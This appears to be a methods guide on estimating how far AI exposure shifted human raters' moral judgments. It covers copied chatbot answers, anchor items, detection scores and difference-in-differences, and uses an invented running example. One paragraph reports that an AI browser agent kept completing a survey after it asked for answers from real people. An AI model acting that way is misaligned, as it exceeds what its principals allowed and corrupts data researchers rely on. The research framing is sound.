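Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers varied. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In one contested case, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 on their usual ones. Answers were less stable when the two patients were nearly equal by the participant's own apparent priorities. To detect a shift, a developer needs some of these close cases, although individual answers also vary most on them.

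Reversed verdicts change the average only if more go in one direction than the other. Suppose that 50 raters judge all 400 cases twice, and that 14% of verdicts reverse between the two sittings, half in each direction. If the reversals are independent, chance would usually move the overall average by only about a quarter of a point, so momentary error of this kind couldn't produce an 8-point rise.

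A general increase in careless answers could have a larger effect, because it pulls the average towards 50%. If a tenth of raters' answers became coin tosses, an average of 40% would rise to 41%. Coin tosses would have to make up 80% of answers to produce the whole rise, and the developer would surely notice that. But carelessness could explain part of the rise, so it is worth including clear cases and repeating a few items within a session to check for it.

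The published studies give only a rough idea of the noise to expect. Boerstler and colleagues measured how consistent individuals were and did not test whether the group's average moved. The studies also lasted weeks, not years. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each kidney session. They found that a person's models from two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). The developer should therefore measure its own noise floor by asking some of its 2026 raters to judge the anchor items again a week later. If their average moves by 3 points in a week, a 5-point change over five years is much weaker evidence that raters' views shifted.

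### When the same answer means something else

Ratings can also shift because raters have started to use a category differently. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that this can happen within a single session. They asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. The proposals were ethical, ambiguous or unethical, according to earlier ratings by other people. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant, describe it as a remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch.

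Half the students saw a constant mix in which a third of the proposals were unethical. For the other half, the share started at a third and fell in steps after the 96th proposal to about 4%. As clear violations became rare, the second group widened their idea of what counted as unethical and became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the first group did not.

The developer's average moved the other way, towards acceptance. Levari and colleagues tested that direction only with coloured dots, and found that people who were shown more blue dots became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. If moral judgments work the same way, raters who saw serious violations more often in 2026 than in 2021 would find minor ones more acceptable. This shift could happen simply because the developer now sends raters more output from adversarial testing.

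This complicates the advice to hide anchor items among new cases, because raters judge the anchor items partly by comparison with the new cases. The developer should match the new cases to the 2021 workload, with about the same share of severe, mild and harmless conduct in a similar order. It could also randomly vary the share of severe cases each rater sees. If raters who see more severe cases accept more of the anchor items, the difference shows how much the mix affects their judgments.

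Telling raters to hold their standard constant may not be enough. With the dots, the effect persisted when people knew that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the researchers paid them to be consistent. Levari and colleagues did not try either remedy on the ethics task, so the remedies might work better there. A session with students also doesn't show what happens to someone who rates for months. But controlling the mix of cases takes little effort and doesn't depend on raters' ability to monitor themselves.

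New guidelines can have the same effect more openly. If the 2026 instructions add a rule to mark conduct unacceptable only if it harms someone, a rater who disapproves of a harmless lie must mark it acceptable.

The developer can estimate the effect of the instructions by randomly assigning raters to the 2021 or the 2026 version, having both groups judge the same cases, and comparing their ratings. The estimate will be too small if raters who have worked under the new instructions for years keep following them after reading the old ones, a habit that newly recruited raters don't have.

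### Rescoring old scripts

Educational testing has a standard way to detect changes in how people mark. To compare this year's essays with those from an earlier year, a testing programme mixes some of the old essays in with the new ones and hides the original marks. The old essays haven't changed, so a consistent rise in their marks means that the markers have become more generous.

In an invented example, the original markers gave the old essays an average of 3.0, and the new markers give the same essays 3.3. This year's essays average 3.5. The new markers are 0.3 points more generous, which explains all but 0.2 points of the apparent 0.5-point improvement. The programme can then retrain its markers or adjust the new scores.

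Anchor items apply the same method to moral judgment, but the result is harder to interpret. An exam measures pupils, so any drift in the markers' standard is an error, whereas a moral rating measures the raters themselves. If raters accept more of the same old cases than they did before, they may be using the rating form differently, or they may sincerely have become more lenient, which is the change the developer is looking for.

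If the 2021 form also asked factual questions about each case, such as whether the manager had told the other applicants about a family connection, the developer can ask those questions again. Different answers would point to careless reading or a confusing form. If the factual answers stay the same while the moral verdicts change, those explanations become less likely, although raters could still be using the word "acceptable" differently.

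Practice can also change a rater's standards. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), the same people labeled the same texts before and after their main work, which was identifying techniques of social influence, and the researchers compared each person's two sets of labels. A developer can copy this design by giving each new rater a set of anchor items at the start of a contract and again at the end. If raters become more lenient over a few months of work, whichever year they start, then an average from experienced raters in 2026 isn't comparable with one from beginners in 2021. But if those months were spent rating a chatbot's answers, AI exposure could also have caused the change. Comparing these raters with others who spend the same months on texts written by people would help separate the two effects.

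Having every rater judge one common set of cases also helps. Before their ethics experiment, Levari and colleagues had 361 people rate 381 proposals. Each person saw 61 proposals from one of six lists, plus 15 that everyone saw. The researchers used the common proposals to check how closely all the raters agreed, and agreement was high. With a similar set, a developer can tell whether one batch of raters is stricter than another or just happened to receive worse cases.

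### From 8 points to 5

In the invented example, the developer first corrects the 2026 average of 48% for the change in who is rating. It divides raters into groups that it can identify in both years, takes each group's 2026 average, and combines those averages in the 2021 proportions:

reweighted average = sum over groups of (share of group in 2021 × average of group in 2026)

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only age matters. In 2026, raters under 35 accept 52% of cases and older raters accept 42%. The younger group grew from 40% of the pool in 2021 to 60% in 2026.

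| | Raters under 35 | Raters 35 and over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance in 2026 | 52% | 42% | |
| Share of the 2026 pool | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| Share of the 2021 pool | 40% | 60% | 46% |

With the 2021 proportions, the average is 46%. The remaining 2 points came from the larger share of young raters.

Reweighting reduces precision somewhat, since each older rater counts for more than twice as much as each younger one. In this case, 1,000 raters would give about as much information as 857 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also corrects only for characteristics that the developer recorded. Two pools can match on age, sex and education and still differ in religion or patience. If all the 2021 raters came from one marketplace and all the 2026 raters from another, no weights can correct for that, because the new pool contains nobody from the old marketplace, and the developer would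 have to recruit there again.

The reweighted result applies to a pool like the one in 2021, whereas the sum at the start of this reference applies to the people who rated in 2026. The two match if all groups changed by the same amount. If younger raters changed more, the 2021 proportions give them less weight, so the remaining change is smaller.

Next, to correct for the change in instructions, the developer uses a random half of its raters, who were given the 2021 instructions. After reweighting, they average 45%, while the raters given the 2026 instructions average 46%, so the new instructions account for another percentage point.

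| Step | Average in 2026 | Rise since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| As collected, with 2026 instructions | 48% | 8 points |
| Reweighted to the 2021 demographics | 46% | 6 points |
| Reweighted, with 2021 instructions | 45% | 5 points |

Would these 5 points appear again with another set of similar cases? Some cases rose by much more than 5 points and others fell. If the standard deviation of the change across cases is 20 points, the standard error of the average change is

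20 / √400 = 1 point

The 95% margin is about twice that, so the interval runs from roughly 3 to 7 points. With only a dozen raters per case in each year, chance differences between raters would produce a standard deviation of about 20 even if opinion shifted by about the same amount in every case.

The calculation ignores rater clustering. It treats the 400 changes as separate pieces of evidence, although the same raters produced many of them. A few unusually lenient people in the 2026 pool would push up all the cases they judged, and adding more cases wouldn't cancel their influence. Suppose that 50 people judged every case in 2021 and 50 others judged every case in 2026 with the old instructions, and that raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 10 points. The choice of raters then adds its own standard error:

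√(10²/50 + 10²/50) = 2 points

Combining the two sources gives √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points. The margin becomes 4.4 points and the interval runs from 0.6 to 9.4, so the data that seemed to show a clear rise would barely rule out no rise.

With real data, the developer can estimate this by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample from its own data, allowing items to repeat, and recalculating the result each time. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* did this 10,000 times by resampling texts. To generalise to other raters as well as other cases, the developer should resample both. If the interval is too wide, hiring more raters will help more than adding cases.

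With 5 points as the best estimate, the developer can attribute 3 of the original 8 points to the pool and the instructions. The other 5 may still include unrecorded differences between the pools and, if raters worked unsupervised, pasted answers. They also include any organic change during those five years, which long-running national surveys can help estimate.

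## Measuring exposure and finding copied answers

In the invented example, a 5-point rise remained after the old cases were re-rated. Part of it may come from verdicts that raters copied from a chatbot. The developer needs a record of each rater's AI exposure to find out how much, and later to compare heavy and light AI users.

### What to record for each rater

A question such as "Do you use AI?" is too crude because it groups raters who ask a chatbot for recipes with raters who ask it whether to forgive a friend. The developer should ask raters how often they use chatbots in general and, separately, how often they use them for moral or personal advice, since those conversations most resemble the judgments the job requires.

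Both questions should cover the time before and during the job. A rater who had talked to a chatbot daily for two years before joining was already exposed on the first day, so their first ratings can't serve as a baseline. A separate question should cover chatbot use during rating, because a rater who asks a chatbot about the case on the screen may be copying its verdict.

The developer can use its own records to find how many hours each rater has spent rating model output. It should separate hours spent on answers about moral questions from hours spent on other answers, such as those about computer code. It also needs to know which model and version each rater used, because different versions can give different moral advice. Many raters won't know the version, but the developer can often work it out from the dates of use.

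### Self-reports, logs and device data

| Source | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Any kind of use, including its purpose | Use that raters forget or hide |
| Chatbot logs that raters agree to share | Dates and number of messages, sometimes the model and topic | Other accounts and chatbots, and raters who decline |
| Device data | Time spent in chatbot apps and websites, including during rating | What the rater asked, and use on other devices |

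Self-reports are easy to collect, but raters have a reason to hide AI use if they think they could lose the job over it. Xu and Malkin asked people at the end of their drone survey whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. They also recorded copying and pasting. All 150 participants on Prolific denied using AI, although the recordings suggested that five of them had. On Mechanical Turk, 19 of the 49 people who took the standard survey said they had used AI, and the recordings suggested that 22 of the other 30 had used it. Some of the admissions may also have been false, since a person who clicks at random will sometimes click "yes".

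Logs and device data don't depend on raters' memory or honesty, but raters who agree to share them may differ from those who refuse. As a compromise, the developer can ask every rater for a self-report and pay a random subset to share logs as well, then compare the two to see how often the self-reports are wrong. The developer can ask only for message counts by date, since the conversations themselves may be very private.

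### How wrong records shrink an effect

Suppose, in a separate invented case, that 100 raters are heavy chatbot users and accept 50% of cases, while 100 others don't use chatbots and accept 42%. The true gap is 8 points. Now suppose that a fifth of each group, at random, gives the wrong answer about their use. The people who report heavy use are then 80 real users and 20 non-users, and the reverse holds for the rest:

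reported users: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 42 = 48.4%

reported non-users: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 42 = 43.6%

The observed gap is 4.8 points, only 60% of the true one. In general,

observed gap = true gap × (share of real users among reported users − share of real users among reported non-users)

Self-report can hide most of the difference between AI users and non-users. If Xu and Malkin's recordings were right and the 19 admissions were true, then on Mechanical Turk everyone who admitted using AI had used it, but so had 73% of those who didn't admit it. Comparing these two groups would have found only 27% of the true gap.

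If the developer knows the two shares from its logs, it can divide the observed gap by the difference between the shares. In the first case, 4.8 / 0.6 recovers the 8 points. The division increases the margin of error by the same factor, so it doesn't restore the lost precision.

This also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the raters' moral views. Raters who are relaxed about breaking rules may be more willing to admit they used a chatbot. Self-reported users would then look more lenient than the rest even if AI had changed nobody's mind. Even with perfect records, people who choose to use AI may have differed from the others before they used it.

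### Suggestions built into the rating tool

Developers sometimes expose raters to AI themselves, by showing a model's suggested answer in the rating tool. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured how much these suggestions affect people on a task with no single right answer. In its main experiment, annotators read excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust or wanting to get back to normal. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

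Without suggestions, the annotators' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels, the overlap rose to 81–87%, depending on how the tool displayed them. One display labeled the suggestions as AI-generated, and people still followed them. GPT-4's measured performance against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its answers hadn't changed.

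A developer might easily mistake this influence for better work. When the tool highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance, their overlap with the labels that all five annotators had chosen rose from 8% to 38%, and developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality. Annotators who saw suggestions also felt more confident. They didn't work faster, so a developer couldn't have detected from their timing that they relied on the model. Yet the suggestions changed the results considerably. Annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them.

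The experiment tested how annotators chose themes, not how they made moral judgments, and raters may hold a moral view more firmly than a label for someone else's remark. It also can't show whether the influence outlasts the suggestions, because each annotator worked either with them or without them throughout. A developer whose tool makes suggestions could find out by switching them on for a random half of its raters and later giving everyone anchor items without suggestions. It should in any case log every suggestion a rater sees. It could also ask for the rater's own verdict before showing each suggestion, to keep an answer that predates that exposure.

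### How common copying is

The first estimates date from 2023. Around 1 June, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an older study and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It attributed 15 to 21 of the 46 new summaries (33–46%) to AI, depending on the confidence threshold, but none of the five that workers had typed without pasting anything.

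*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that around 30% of workers used a language model on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that rate by about half. But summarising is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so workers have more reason to use AI for it than for a question they can answer with one click.

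Xu and Malkin's figures, from July and August 2025, come from a more typical survey. Suspected AI users ranged from 8% of participants on Prolific to 84% on Mechanical Turk. But the 250 participants were split among five versions of the study, so each percentage is based on about 50 people. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, and the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together.

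These rates count only written answers, and Xu and Malkin don't know whether the same people used AI for the multiple-choice questions. Suspected AI users got a simple comprehension question right 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else, although three leading chatbots all answered it correctly. This suggests that many of them answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and some probably clicked through without reading properly. On moral cases, copied answers would pull the average towards the chatbot's verdict, but careless clicks would not.

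A study with only closed questions is closer to moral rating. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, asked Prolific workers whether Reddit posts showed no distress, mild distress or something worse. They banned AI, and their software flagged anyone who copied text from the screen. At the screening stage, before the main task, it flagged 38% of the people who began the study.

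That is far above Xu and Malkin's 8%, but the two rules differ. Xu and Malkin mostly relied on signs that participants had pasted in text from elsewhere, and a multiple-choice question has nowhere to paste it. The 38% probably includes some honest workers, because a person may copy a phrase only to look it up. It would also miss anyone who photographed the screen with a phone.

Researchers who hire online workers have no agreed way of dealing with AI-written answers. Of the 44 in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed such answers, 41 had expected them. Ten of those 41 took no precautions, and five of the ten didn't know which to take. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently. The most common warning signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 researchers. Speed may be a poor guide, since Xu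 and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others (a median of 10 minutes versus 6), though that difference could be due to chance. Nine of the 155 researchers who answered the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

Raters may soon not need to copy anything, because an AI agent can operate the browser and click the answers. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three such agents to fill out their survey. Perplexity's agent finished it in all ten attempts, Claude in five and Gemini in none. When the survey included a request for answers from real people, Claude refused in all 30 attempts, but Perplexity still finished seven of 30. A request not to use AI is easy to add, so it's worth including even though some agents and people will ignore it.

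### Why text detectors can't help with a click

Software that detects AI writing relies on the wording. Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier was 99% accurate in testing, which they attributed to a lack of variety in ChatGPT's summaries. Raters who click an answer leave no text to analyze, so any evidence of copying has to come from their answers across many cases.

How often a rater agrees with the chatbot is a poor check for copying, because honest raters will agree with it on every easy case and some will happen to share its views on the hard ones. Agreement with other raters is no better, since two people who copy the same chatbot agree with each other perfectly.

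Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that gets round both problems. It measures whether two raters agree on something that the chatbot's answers can't explain. For verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", it works as follows:

1. The developer asks the chatbot to judge the cases and sorts them into two piles, the ones it accepts and the ones it rejects.
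2. Within a pile, the developer compares a rater's verdict on one case with another rater's verdict on the same case. A match earns a point.
3. It then compares the first rater's verdict on that case with the other rater's verdict on a different case from the same pile. A match costs a point.
4. It averages the results over many cases and other raters, and weights the two piles by their size.

A copier gives the same answer to every case in a pile. Their answers therefore match another rater's as often on different cases as on the same case, so the points cancel out.

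In the invented example below, the chatbot accepts all four cases. Ana and Ben judge for themselves, while Carl copies the chatbot. The table compares Ana and Carl with Ben, using every pair of different cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Matches with Ben, same case | Matches with Ben, different cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | Yes | No | No | | | |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 4 | 5 of 12 | 0.33 |
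| Carl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 of 4 | 6 of 12 | 0 |

Ana scores above zero because she and Ben both object to case 3, which the chatbot accepts. If Ben had also copied the chatbot, he and Carl would have matched on all four cases and on all 12 pairs of different cases, so Carl's score would still be zero. A real test needs far more than four cases, because an honest rater could score zero on four by chance.

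### What the score assumes

The chatbot answers that the developer collects must resemble the ones that raters copied. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so sorting the cases by one set of answers doesn't remove everything that copiers have in common. Zhang and colleagues measure what two people's answers, *A* and *B*, still share after the sorting:

*I*(*A*; *B* | *Z*) = Σ P(*z*) Σ |P(*a*, *b* | *z*) − P(*a* | *z*) P(*b* | *z*)|

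Here *z* is the chatbot's answer, the first sum runs over its possible values, and the second runs over all pairs of answers the two people can give. The result is zero if, within each pile, knowing one person's answer doesn't help predict the other's.

The score works only if *I* is larger for two honest raters than for any pair that includes a copier. That condition is enough to catch raters who copy or guess on some cases and answer honestly on the rest. Raters who work out their own verdict and then blend it with the chatbot's are harder to catch. Ruling out any gain from blending would require *I* to be close to zero for every pair that includes a copier.

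Zhang and colleagues checked these conditions on two sets of human labels, one about offensive comments and one about which of two AI answers is better. The stricter condition generally failed, but the weaker one held as long as the same model supplied both the copied answers and the answers used for sorting. If raters copy from one chatbot and the developer sorts by another's answers, copied answers can keep some of their apparent value. A developer that doesn't know which chatbot its raters use can calculate the score with several and take the lowest.

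The researchers then replaced some labellers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or usually gave the most common answer. They measured the chance that a real labeller would outscore a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the comparisons of AI answers, this chance averaged 0.85 with the new score and 0.70 with a version that skipped the sorting. On offensive comments, the gain was smaller, from 0.92 to 0.94. These results are for cheats the researchers designed themselves, and some of the labellers they counted as honest may also have been cheating.

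The method has other weaknesses. Simpler methods can work better when there are few copiers or each copies from a different model, because such copiers already stand out from the other raters. The score also depends on agreement with other people, so a thoughtful rater with unusual moral views could score as low as a copier. The tests used GPT-4 and four other models that are now old. If current chatbots predict human verdicts more closely, honest raters will have less in common beyond what the chatbot's answers predict. The developer can check this on its 2021 ratings, which nobody could have copied from ChatGPT.

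### Raters who have come to agree with the model

Suppose Carl never opens a chatbot while he works. He has talked to one for two years, found its reasons convincing, and now judges these cases as it does. His answers and his score of zero are the same as before, but he isn't cheating, because the developer asked for his own judgment and he gave it.

The score doesn't distinguish between these two versions of Carl. Someone who copies half their answers can also get the same score as someone whom the chatbot has persuaded about half the cases. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work the related problem of separating harmful cheating from productive use of AI. A clearly positive score is more informative, since it shows that a rater's verdicts have something in common with other people's that the chatbot's answers don't explain.

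A low score is therefore a reason to test a rater under conditions where copying is impossible. If a developer studying AI influence simply discarded its low scorers, it would remove the raters whose minds AI may have changed, and the remaining ratings would make AI's effect look smaller than it was.

### Sessions without devices

Researchers can tell copying from sincere agreement by taking the chatbot away, because raters who have adopted its view will still hold it when they have no answers to copy.

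The developer recruits raters who are willing to attend a supervised session, then randomly assigns half of them to attend one. If raters chose for themselves, those who attended might be more honest than those who stayed at home. The supervised half judges the anchor items on the developer's computers, with no phones and no access to other websites. The other half judges the same items at home as usual, with the same instructions and pay.

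In the running example, raters working at home have a corrected average of 45%, up from 40% in 2021. The supervised average, with the same corrections, would divide the rise like this:

| Supervised average | Rise due to copying | Rise in raters' own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 43% | 2 points | 3 points |
| 40% | 5 points | 0 points |

With 50 raters in each group and the same spread in personal leniency as before, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the developer couldn't distinguish the middle row from the first. A better design would have every rater judge half the cases at home and half under supervision, with the order and the division of cases randomized, so that each rater's general leniency largely cancels out.

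Supervision may change people's answers for reasons unrelated to chatbots. In an in-person pilot with student volunteers, Xu and Malkin didn't see some habits that were common online, such as browsing other websites during the survey. People in a supervised room may read more carefully, or give stricter verdicts because someone is watching. To check for this, the developer could let a third group keep their phones and use an ordinary browser in the same room. If this group's average differs from the device-free group's, supervision alone can't explain the difference. Some people will be too embarrassed to copy in front of a supervisor, so the difference may understate how much people copy at home.

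Remote sessions cost less than in-person ones. For these, Xu and Malkin suggest browsers that block other programs and websites and, as a last resort, screen recording. Neither would reveal a second phone on the desk. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend considering laboratory or supervised online sessions when a study depends on genuine human answers. Neither team tested how well these measures work.

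A device-free session removes short-lived influence as well as copying. A rater at home might read a chatbot's argument, find it convincing for ten minutes and answer accordingly. That effect would disappear in the supervised room, even though the rater meant every answer. Any remaining shift is a change in how raters judge without help, and it could be due to chatbots or to anything else that has influenced them since 2021.

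## Comparing raters with more and less AI exposure

Suppose that in the invented example the device-free sessions also gave an average of 45%, so copied answers explain none of the remaining 5-point rise. The raters' own judgments have changed, and the developer has to work out how much of the change is organic. Raters with little AI exposure can help with this, because chatbots can't have influenced them much directly.

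The comparison should use ratings from device-free sessions, since heavy AI users probably copy more answers from AI than light users. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions to online studies. The workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of the submissions, but the odds that they had done so roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use.

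### Why one comparison of users and non-users proves little

In the example, 1,000 raters judged the anchor items in both 2021 and 2026. By 2026, 600 of them were heavy AI users and 400 were light users. That year, the heavy users accepted 47% of the cases on average, and the light users accepted 43%.

That 4-point gap is weak evidence of AI's effect, because heavy users may have been more lenient before they ever used a chatbot. If heavy users had also accepted 47% and light users 43% in 2021, neither group would have changed. If the 2021 figures had been 44% and 41%, heavy users would have risen by 3 points and light users by 2, a difference of 1 point that AI could account for. In the example, heavy users started at 40% and light users at 41%, so they rose by 7 and 2 points. All three cases produce the same gap in 2026, so a developer without earlier ratings can't tell which one happened.

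### Difference-in-differences

*Difference-in-differences* uses the change among light users to estimate how heavy users would have changed without AI. Let *N* be the average that the heavy users would have given in 2026 with no AI exposure. If both groups would have changed equally, then

*N* − 40 = 43 − 41

and *N* is 42%. The heavy users' actual average is 47%, which is 5 points higher. In one line,

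estimate = (47 − 40) − (43 − 41) = 5 points

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences*, set out what has to be true for this to work. The main assumption is *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. It holds, for example, if

rating = the rater's usual leniency + a change that everyone shares that year + chance

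The groups can differ in how lenient they usually are, because subtracting each person's 2021 rating removes that difference. But the comparison works only if nothing except AI made one group's ratings change more than the other's. It also assumes that AI had no effect on the first round, which is reasonable for ratings from 2021, and that one person's AI use doesn't affect another person's ratings.

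The parallel trends assumption also depends on the scale. A social change that raises acceptance from 40% to 45% in one group might raise it from 5% to only 7% in a much stricter group. Both groups in the example started near 40%, so the choice of scale hardly matters.

If individual raters' changes have a standard deviation of 11 points, the standard error of the estimate is

√(11²/600 + 11²/400) = 0.7 points

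which gives a 95% margin of about 1.4 points. The effect on heavy users would then be between 3.6 and 6.4 points.

The whole pool rose by 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5 points. If AI did not affect the light users, it accounts for 0.6 × 5 = 3 of those points, and the other 2 are organic change.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose the developer finds older ratings showing that, before 2021, the raters who later became heavy users were already becoming more lenient by 0.4 points a year more than the others. Chatbots can't have caused that difference. If the gap kept growing at the same rate for another five years, it would account for 2 of the 5 points. The estimate for heavy users would then fall to 3 points, and the part of the pool's rise attributed to AI would fall to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points.

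*Spillover* has the opposite effect. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 49% used chatbots but 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Light users may also take advice from friends who got it from a chatbot. If such influence raised the light users' average by 1 point, organic change would be 1 point, not 2. AI would then have raised heavy users by 6 points and light users by 1, so its share would be 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 points.

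| Assumption | Organic change, heavy users | Organic change, light users | AI effect, heavy users | AI effect, light users | AI's share of the 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends, no spillover | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy users already moving 0.4 points a year faster | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Spillover of 1 point | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |

The assumptions matter more than sampling error. All four rows fit the same ratings, but AI's share ranges from 1.8 to 4 points depending on the assumptions. Sampling error alone gives a narrower range, about 2.2 to 3.8 points. Four times as many raters would halve the sampling error but wouldn't narrow the range that comes from the assumptions.

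Roth and colleagues warn that checks of earlier trends often have little chance of detecting a difference. Suppose the same 1,000 raters had also judged the cases in 2019, and their changes from 2019 to 2021 had the same standard deviation of 11 points. A true difference of 0.4 points a year would produce a gap of 0.8 points over those two years, with a margin of error of 1.4. The developer would miss it about four times in five. Extending the estimate to five years would multiply both the gap and its margin by 2.5, so the correction would be 2 points, give or take 3.5.

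Earlier trends also can't rule out that the change in judgment came before the AI use. The developer sorted raters by their AI use in 2026, and people who had become more relaxed about rules for other reasons may have been more willing to start using AI.

Another problem is that raters started using AI in different years. Suppose one group started in 2023 and another in 2025. From 2024 to 2026, the early group's leniency score rises by another 3 points as AI's influence builds up, while the late group's rises by 2. A developer who uses the early group as the comparison would estimate AI's effect as 2 − 3 = −1 point, although AI made both groups more lenient. Roth and colleagues explain that a standard regression can include such "forbidden" comparisons and may give an estimate with the wrong sign. It is safer to compare new users only with raters who have not yet started using AI.

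### Who does not use AI

AI use varies a lot with age, which makes parallel trends harder to believe. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of US adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The contrast is sharper in the European Union. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), in 2025 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74.

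Age can affect how people's judgments change, as well as what their judgments are at the start. Between 2021 and 2026, many raters in their twenties will have found their first permanent job or had a child, and either could change how they judge a case about work or family. Few raters in their sixties will have done either in that time.

AI use also varies with education and income. In the EU, 49% of people with a high level of formal education used generative AI, compared with 22% of those with little or none. In the United States, 66% of people with upper incomes used chatbots, compared with 41% of those with lower incomes. Use also varies by country, from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark, and may vary by occupation. In a survey of public employees in several countries, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work* (2026) found that 93% of those in technology and digital services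 used AI at work, compared with 53% in social welfare and housing. Someone who handles benefit claims all day may come to judge dishonesty differently from someone who maintains databases.

The evidence on gender is less consistent. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian speakers and found that women's odds of using a chatbot were 60% lower than those of men of similar age, education and income. If 80% of men used one, about 62% of comparable women would. But the gap was only 3 percentage points in Gottfried and colleagues' survey and 5 in Eurostat's. Savoldi and colleagues recruited volunteers online, so part of their larger gap may come from who chose to answer.

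People have different reasons for not using AI. When Eurostat asked non-users for their main reason, 64% said they felt no need for generative AI and 7% named privacy or security. Savoldi and colleagues classed about 60% of their non-users as deliberate and 40% as lacking the knowledge or skills. People who do use AI don't necessarily approve of it. Adults under 30 were the heaviest users in the US survey, yet 48% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society, a larger share than in any older group.

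### How annotation work selects its raters

Raters on online marketplaces use AI more than the general population does. In August 2025, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 US adults on Prolific, chosen to resemble the country in age, sex and ethnicity (*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, 2026). Of these, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of all US adults in a Pew survey from the same year. A sample can therefore match the population on demographics and still contain a much higher share of AI users.

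Li and colleagues suspect that their recruitment notice, titled "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", attracted people interested in the subject. They also cite evidence that Prolific users know more about technology than most people. Sehgal and colleagues recruited 2,500 workers in July 2026 without screening for AI use, and about 63% still reported using ChatGPT at least weekly.

Rating work adds to raters' AI exposure, so the developer can't count people who compare chatbot answers all day as light users just because they never use a chatbot at home.

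Firms also choose raters partly for the judgments they make. For example, OpenAI's screening test for the InstructGPT contractors scored candidates partly on how well they agreed with the researchers' labels. A firm may keep checking raters after hiring them by mixing in cases with known answers and dismissing people who get too many "wrong".

On moral cases, dismissals can create a trend by themselves. Suppose that 100 raters have no AI exposure. Over five years, half become 10 points more lenient and half become 10 points stricter, so their average doesn't move. The firm checks them against a lenient answer key and dismisses 20 of the 50 who became stricter. The average change among the remaining 80 is

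(50 × 10 − 30 × 10) / 80 = 2.5 points

The returning raters are more lenient as a group, even though AI changed nobody's mind. If the firm runs these checks mainly on chatbot-rating jobs, where most of its heavy AI users work, the 2.5 points would appear in a difference-in-differences estimate as an effect of AI exposure. The developer should therefore record whom it dismissed and why, and pay some of those people to judge the anchor items again.

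### Matching and weighting

The developer can make the two groups more alike before comparing them. With *matching*, it pairs each heavy user with a light user of the same age, country and education, and compares changes within pairs. With *weighting*, it counts some light users more than others so that, as a group, they resemble the heavy users, as it did to make the 2026 pool resemble the 2021 pool.

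Suppose that in the running example half of the 600 heavy users were under 35 in 2021, but only 100 of the 400 light users were. Those 100 rose by 5 points and the 300 older light users by 1, which gives the average rise of 2. Weighted to match the heavy users' ages, the light users' rise is

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 points

The estimate for heavy users drops from 5 points to 4, and AI's share drops from 3 points to 2.4. Weighting reduces precision moderately, since the 400 weighted light users provide about as much information as 300 unweighted ones.

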